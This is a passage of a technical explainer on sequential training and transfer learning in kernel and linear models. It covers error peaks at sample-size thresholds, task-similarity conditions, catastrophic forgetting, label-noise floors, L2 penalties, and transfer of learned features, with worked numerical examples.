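If the model grows while the sample sizes stay fixed, the number of peaks depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose A has 200 examples, B has 100, σ² = 0.2, and both tasks share a target of variance 1 that depends on a few of the p inputs. By the formula, the error is 0.2 at p = 50, infinite at p = 100, 0.6 at p = 150, infinite at p = 200, and about 0.59 at p = 300. The error peaks at p = 100, where the model can just fit B, and at p = 200, where it can just fit A.

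If the order is reversed, only the peak at p = 200 remains. When p is near 100, the 200 examples in the later task determine every parameter, which undoes the damage from the earlier task.

Lin and colleagues plotted the error against p for eight tasks of 50 examples each. Because the sample sizes are equal, the thresholds coincide and the error has a single peak at p = 50. A joint fit to all 400 examples would instead peak at p = 400, where training in sequence has no peak.

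They conclude that large models are more likely to beat small ones when the noise is strong or the tasks are dissimilar, because the error then falls further after the peak. In their example with eight unrelated targets, though, the error falls after the peak because the largest models learn almost nothing. Without noise, their formula puts the error past the peak at 1.75 − 0.75r⁸, where r = 1 − 50/p. As p grows without limit, this approaches 1, the error of always predicting zero.

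### How similar the tasks must be

Karakida and Akaho find that, without label noise and when A has far more examples than B, the error on B is 2(1 − ρ) times the error from training on B alone. The network has already learned A's target, so it only has to learn the difference between the two targets, which has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of B's target. Transfer helps if ρ is above 1/2. At ρ = 0.8 the error is 40% of what training on B alone would give, and at ρ = 0.3 it is 140%.

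They also prove that, for any pair of sample sizes, transfer harms B if ρ is below √γ_A/(1 + √γ_A). This guarantee is weaker than the threshold of 1/2. At γ_A = 0.25, for example, it covers only similarities below 1/3.

Label noise raises the bar. For equally strong modes and s_A below 1, the formula gives the condition that Hedges found for linear transfer without penalties:

ρ > ½ + σ²/(2(1 − s_A))

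With σ² = 0.2, the threshold is 0.7 at s_A = 0.5 and reaches 1 at s_A = 0.8.

Karakida and Akaho tested the noise-free theory on trained networks with 4,000 units per hidden layer, 10 inputs and 100 examples in each task. The average errors over 50 runs followed the theoretical lines. The error on B fell linearly as ρ rose, and the error on A after training on B also fell linearly, but much more steeply.

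### Forgetting

A steep line means that even a small difference between the tasks causes forgetting, a rise in the error on A during training on B. When both samples are large, the network learns B's target, so its error on A is 2(1 − ρ) times the target's variance. At ρ = 0.99 this is 2% of the variance, whereas the error after training on A alone would have been close to zero. The similarity needed to avoid forgetting therefore approaches 1 as the samples grow.

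In this theory, forgetting always gets worse as ρ falls. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead finds the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, if the model is sufficiently overparameterised. The results differ at least partly because they define similarity differently. Lin and colleagues point out that two tasks can share input features but need opposite outputs from them. Such tasks are moderately similar by the number of features they share but opposite by ρ, and they interfere more than tasks with no features in common.

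A network can also forget when both tasks have the same target and no label noise. Karakida and Akaho call this self-knowledge forgetting. If A has far more examples than B, the error after B is 1/(1 − γ_B) times the error after A. Since γ_B lies between 0 and 1, training on B always increases the error in this case.

Training on A first also hurts when B has far more examples than A. The final error is then 1/(1 − γ_A) times the error from training on B alone. Both errors go to zero as n_B grows, but their ratio stays at this value. For a kernel whose strengths fall as k⁻ᵃ, γ_A is 1 − 1/a and the ratio is a, so at a = 2 the small first task doubles the error.

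The weak modes cause this. A small sample cannot determine them, but fitting it exactly still gives them random values. On average, these values add an error of γ_A/(1 − γ_A) times the target's variance along each weak mode. Training on a large second sample corrects the strong modes but leaves the weak ones unlearned, as it would without the first sample, so the extra errors remain.

With equally strong modes, self-knowledge forgetting requires label noise. If σ² = 0, the error after B is (1 − s_B)R_A, which never exceeds R_A. With noise, training on B lowers the error only if R_A is above σ²/(1 − s_B). For σ² = 0.2 and s_B = 0.5, that limit is 0.4, so an error of 0.7 falls to 0.55 and an error of 0.2 rises to 0.3. If s_B is 0.9, an error of 0.2 rises to 1.82, because the second sample is close to its own threshold.

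When the two samples have the same size and the labels are clean, training on the second task always lowers the error. Karakida and Akaho prove that sequential training then also has a lower error than the average of two networks trained separately on A and B. With equally strong modes and s_A = s_B = 0.5, the errors are 0.25 for sequential training, 0.375 for the average and 0.5 for training on a single task.

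Label noise can reverse this ranking. At σ² = 0.2, averaging gives an error of 0.475 and training in sequence gives 0.55, because averaging halves the variance from both tasks while training in sequence keeps all of B's noise. In this example, averaging has the lower error when σ² exceeds 0.125. Without a penalty, pooling the two samples would give the highest error of all, because it would put the fit exactly at s = 1.

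### The noisy error surface

Karakida and Akaho plotted the theoretical error for identical targets over a grid of both sample sizes, using the kernel of a deep network with d = 100 inputs. With clean labels, the error fell steadily as either sample grew. With label noise of variance σ² = 0.00001, the error rose and fell several times across the grid.

This noise matters more than its size suggests, because the target has very little variance in the higher modes. If a group of M equally strong modes has total strength S, the target's variance in the group is M(S/M)² = S²/M. For example, with group strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9 and with 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic modes, the target's variance is 0.01 in the linear group, about 0.000012 in the quadratic group and less than 0.0000001 in the cubic group. Noise of 0.00001 is a thousandth of the linear variance, but almost as large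 as the quadratic variance and more than a hundred times the cubic variance.

A surface that peaks at σ² = 0.00001 doesn't mean that sequential training is unusually sensitive to noise. Each learning stage can still peak at most once for each sample size.

Label noise also removes a symmetry between the tasks. With clean labels and identical targets (ρ = 1), training on A and then B gives the same error as training on B and then A, whatever the two sample sizes, because aᵢ and bᵢ enter the noise-free part of the formula in the same way. They enter the noise part differently, because training on B partly overwrites the noise from A, while no later task overwrites the noise from B.

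For equally strong modes with σ² = 0.2, training at s = 0.9 and then at s = 0.5 gives an error of 1.15, while the reverse order gives 1.87. The unlearned part of the target contributes 0.05 to the error in both cases, and the rest comes from noise. If one of two samples has to be near its threshold, it is better to train on that one first.

Karakida and Akaho derive another expression that shows the asymmetry. Ordinary kernel regression on the pooled data inverts the full matrix of similarities between examples. Their expression for the sequentially trained network inverts the same matrix with the blocks above the diagonal set to zero. The fit to B therefore depends on the examples in A, through the predictions they produced, but the fit to A does not depend on B.

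### Many tasks and a floor of noise

With more than two tasks, each new task overwrites some of the noise learned from earlier tasks and adds its own. Karakida and Akaho prove that with clean labels, the error falls with every task if all tasks have the same target and number of examples. With noisy labels, the noise's contribution to the error settles at a positive constant.

When all modes are equally strong and every task has s examples per mode, the error approaches σ²/(1 − s) as tasks are added. At σ² = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the error falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 over three tasks and levels off at 0.4. At s = 0.9 and the same σ², the limit is 2, so every additional task raises the error.

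The researchers looked for the same behaviour in ordinary deep networks, which the theory does not cover. They trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each task contained 500 new examples of the same classification problem, with labels corrupted with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They trained the networks until they fitted every label of the current task, without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

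With clean labels, the test error fell from task to task on both datasets. Corrupted labels slowed the fall, and more corruption left a higher error. The curves had no repeated peaks, but the experiment was unlikely to show any. Peaks appear when the number of examples per task or the size of the network crosses a threshold, and both stayed fixed as the number of tasks grew.

Non-monotonic curves appeared when the tasks had unequal sizes. After a first task of 10,000 examples, a few small tasks raised the test error of both networks. In the corresponding kernel experiment, which began with a task of 4,000 examples, the error kept rising over several later tasks when those tasks were very small. Karakida and Akaho conclude that it can be best to stop after a large task if only a few small ones will follow.

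A penalty on changes to the weights lowers the noise floor. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) analyses sequential linear regression in which training on each task minimises that task's squared error plus λd times the squared distance from the previous solution. The next table applies the paper's formula to identical tasks with σ² = 0.2 and half as many examples per task as inputs.

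| Number of tasks | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | One fit to all the data, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With a strong penalty, each task moves the parameters only a little, so the noise from many tasks averages out, but learning takes longer. The best λ therefore depends on how many tasks will follow. Karpel and colleagues prove that for T tasks it grows in proportion to T/ln T. They suggest tuning λ on a short sequence and scaling it up, for example by a factor of 100 when going from 10 tasks to 1,000.

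The penalty matters most near the threshold. With 0.9 examples per input in each task, the floor is 2 without a penalty and about 0.06 with λ = 1.

In their test on real images, linear models and two-layer networks classified 500 MNIST digits as 0–4 or 5–9. Every task reused the same images and flipped each label with probability 0.2. For both kinds of model, the best penalty grew roughly as the theory predicts. When the target stayed the same, only the flips changed between tasks, so a long sequence amounted to many noisy labellings of one dataset, which makes it unusually easy to average the noise away.

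Karpel and colleagues prove that if the true parameters also vary from task to task, then for any fixed penalty λ, the average error over all the tasks so far eventually rises with each new task. This variation acts much like label noise, and it adds to the noise when they calculate the best penalty.

### What changes when the network learns features

In Karakida and Akaho's theory, the network's internal features don't change, so only the function the network computes carries over from A to B. Keeping the early layers and fitting a new last layer carries over features instead. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, found that this kind of transfer stops working in very wide, lazy networks. In one case, with 800 source examples and about ten times as many hidden units, it reduced the error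 by less than 2%. Narrower networks gained more if the tasks were related.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, analysed very wide networks whose features do change. Their simplest case is a two-layer linear network with clean labels. Training on the source task strengthens the kernel along the source's direction by an amount χ, which grows with the degree of feature learning. They then freeze the features and fit a new last layer to the target task. If the source data are unlimited, the error is

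(1 − s)[1 − α²(2x − x²)], with x = χs/(1 + χs)

where s is the number of target examples per input and α is the alignment between the two true parameter vectors, which plays the part of ρ. Training from scratch gives 1 − s.

The table compares this with continuing to train a lazy network when s = 0.5, χ = 2 and the source task is fully learned. Training from scratch gives 0.5.

| Similarity of the targets | Lazy network that continues from A | New last layer on learned features |
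|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.13 |

The right-hand column has no similarity threshold, since α appears only as a square and plentiful source data never does harm. An opposite target is as useful as an identical one because the new last layer can reverse the sign of the feature. The lazy network does better for identical tasks because it keeps the whole solution.

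Transfer can again be worse than training from scratch when the source data are limited, because sampling errors enter the features. Lauditi and colleagues solve the extreme case, in which feature learning is so strong that only one direction survives. If the source has s_A examples per input, with s_A at most 1, and its errors are unrelated to the target, the final error is 1 − s_Aα². For identical tasks and s_A = 0.5, the error is 0.5 and more target data do not reduce it, so training from scratch is better when s exceeds 0.5.

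Their linear models have no label noise, but adding noise to the source labels is straightforward in this extreme case. The surviving direction is the direction of the source's minimum-norm solution, so the error for identical tasks is one minus the squared cosine between that solution and the true parameters. With σ² = 0.2, the error is 0.64 at s_A = 0.5, 0.70 at 0.9, 0.95 at 0.99, 0.67 at 1.1 and 0.17 at 2. Noise in the source still creates a peak at the source's threshold, but the peak is only as high as the error of always predicting zero. Near the threshold, noise makes the source solution very large and changes its direction, and fitting a new last layer corrects only the size.

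Lauditi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on one pair of CIFAR-10 classes with 10,000 images and then on a different pair with 200. The earlier training lowered the test loss on the second task at every degree of feature learning they tried. The benefit shrank as the amount of data for the second task grew. It also depended on the first task, and networks that first learned a fifth-degree polynomial gained nothing on a quadratic one.

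Learned features also make forgetting worse. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 split into a sequence of tasks and varied the degree of feature learning from almost 0 (lazy) to 1. Up to a certain degree, the networks forgot little. Beyond it, forgetting rose sharply, and making the network wider stopped helping. The average error over all tasks was lowest at a degree of about 0.1, whereas more feature learning was always better when the networks trained on the whole dataset at once.

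The best degree of feature learning was the same for narrow and wide networks, so one can find it with less compute on a small model. It moved closer to 1 as the tasks became more similar. These experiments varied the width, the tasks and the degree of feature learning but not the label noise, so they don't show whether the ridges in the lazy theory also appear in networks that learn features throughout the sequence.
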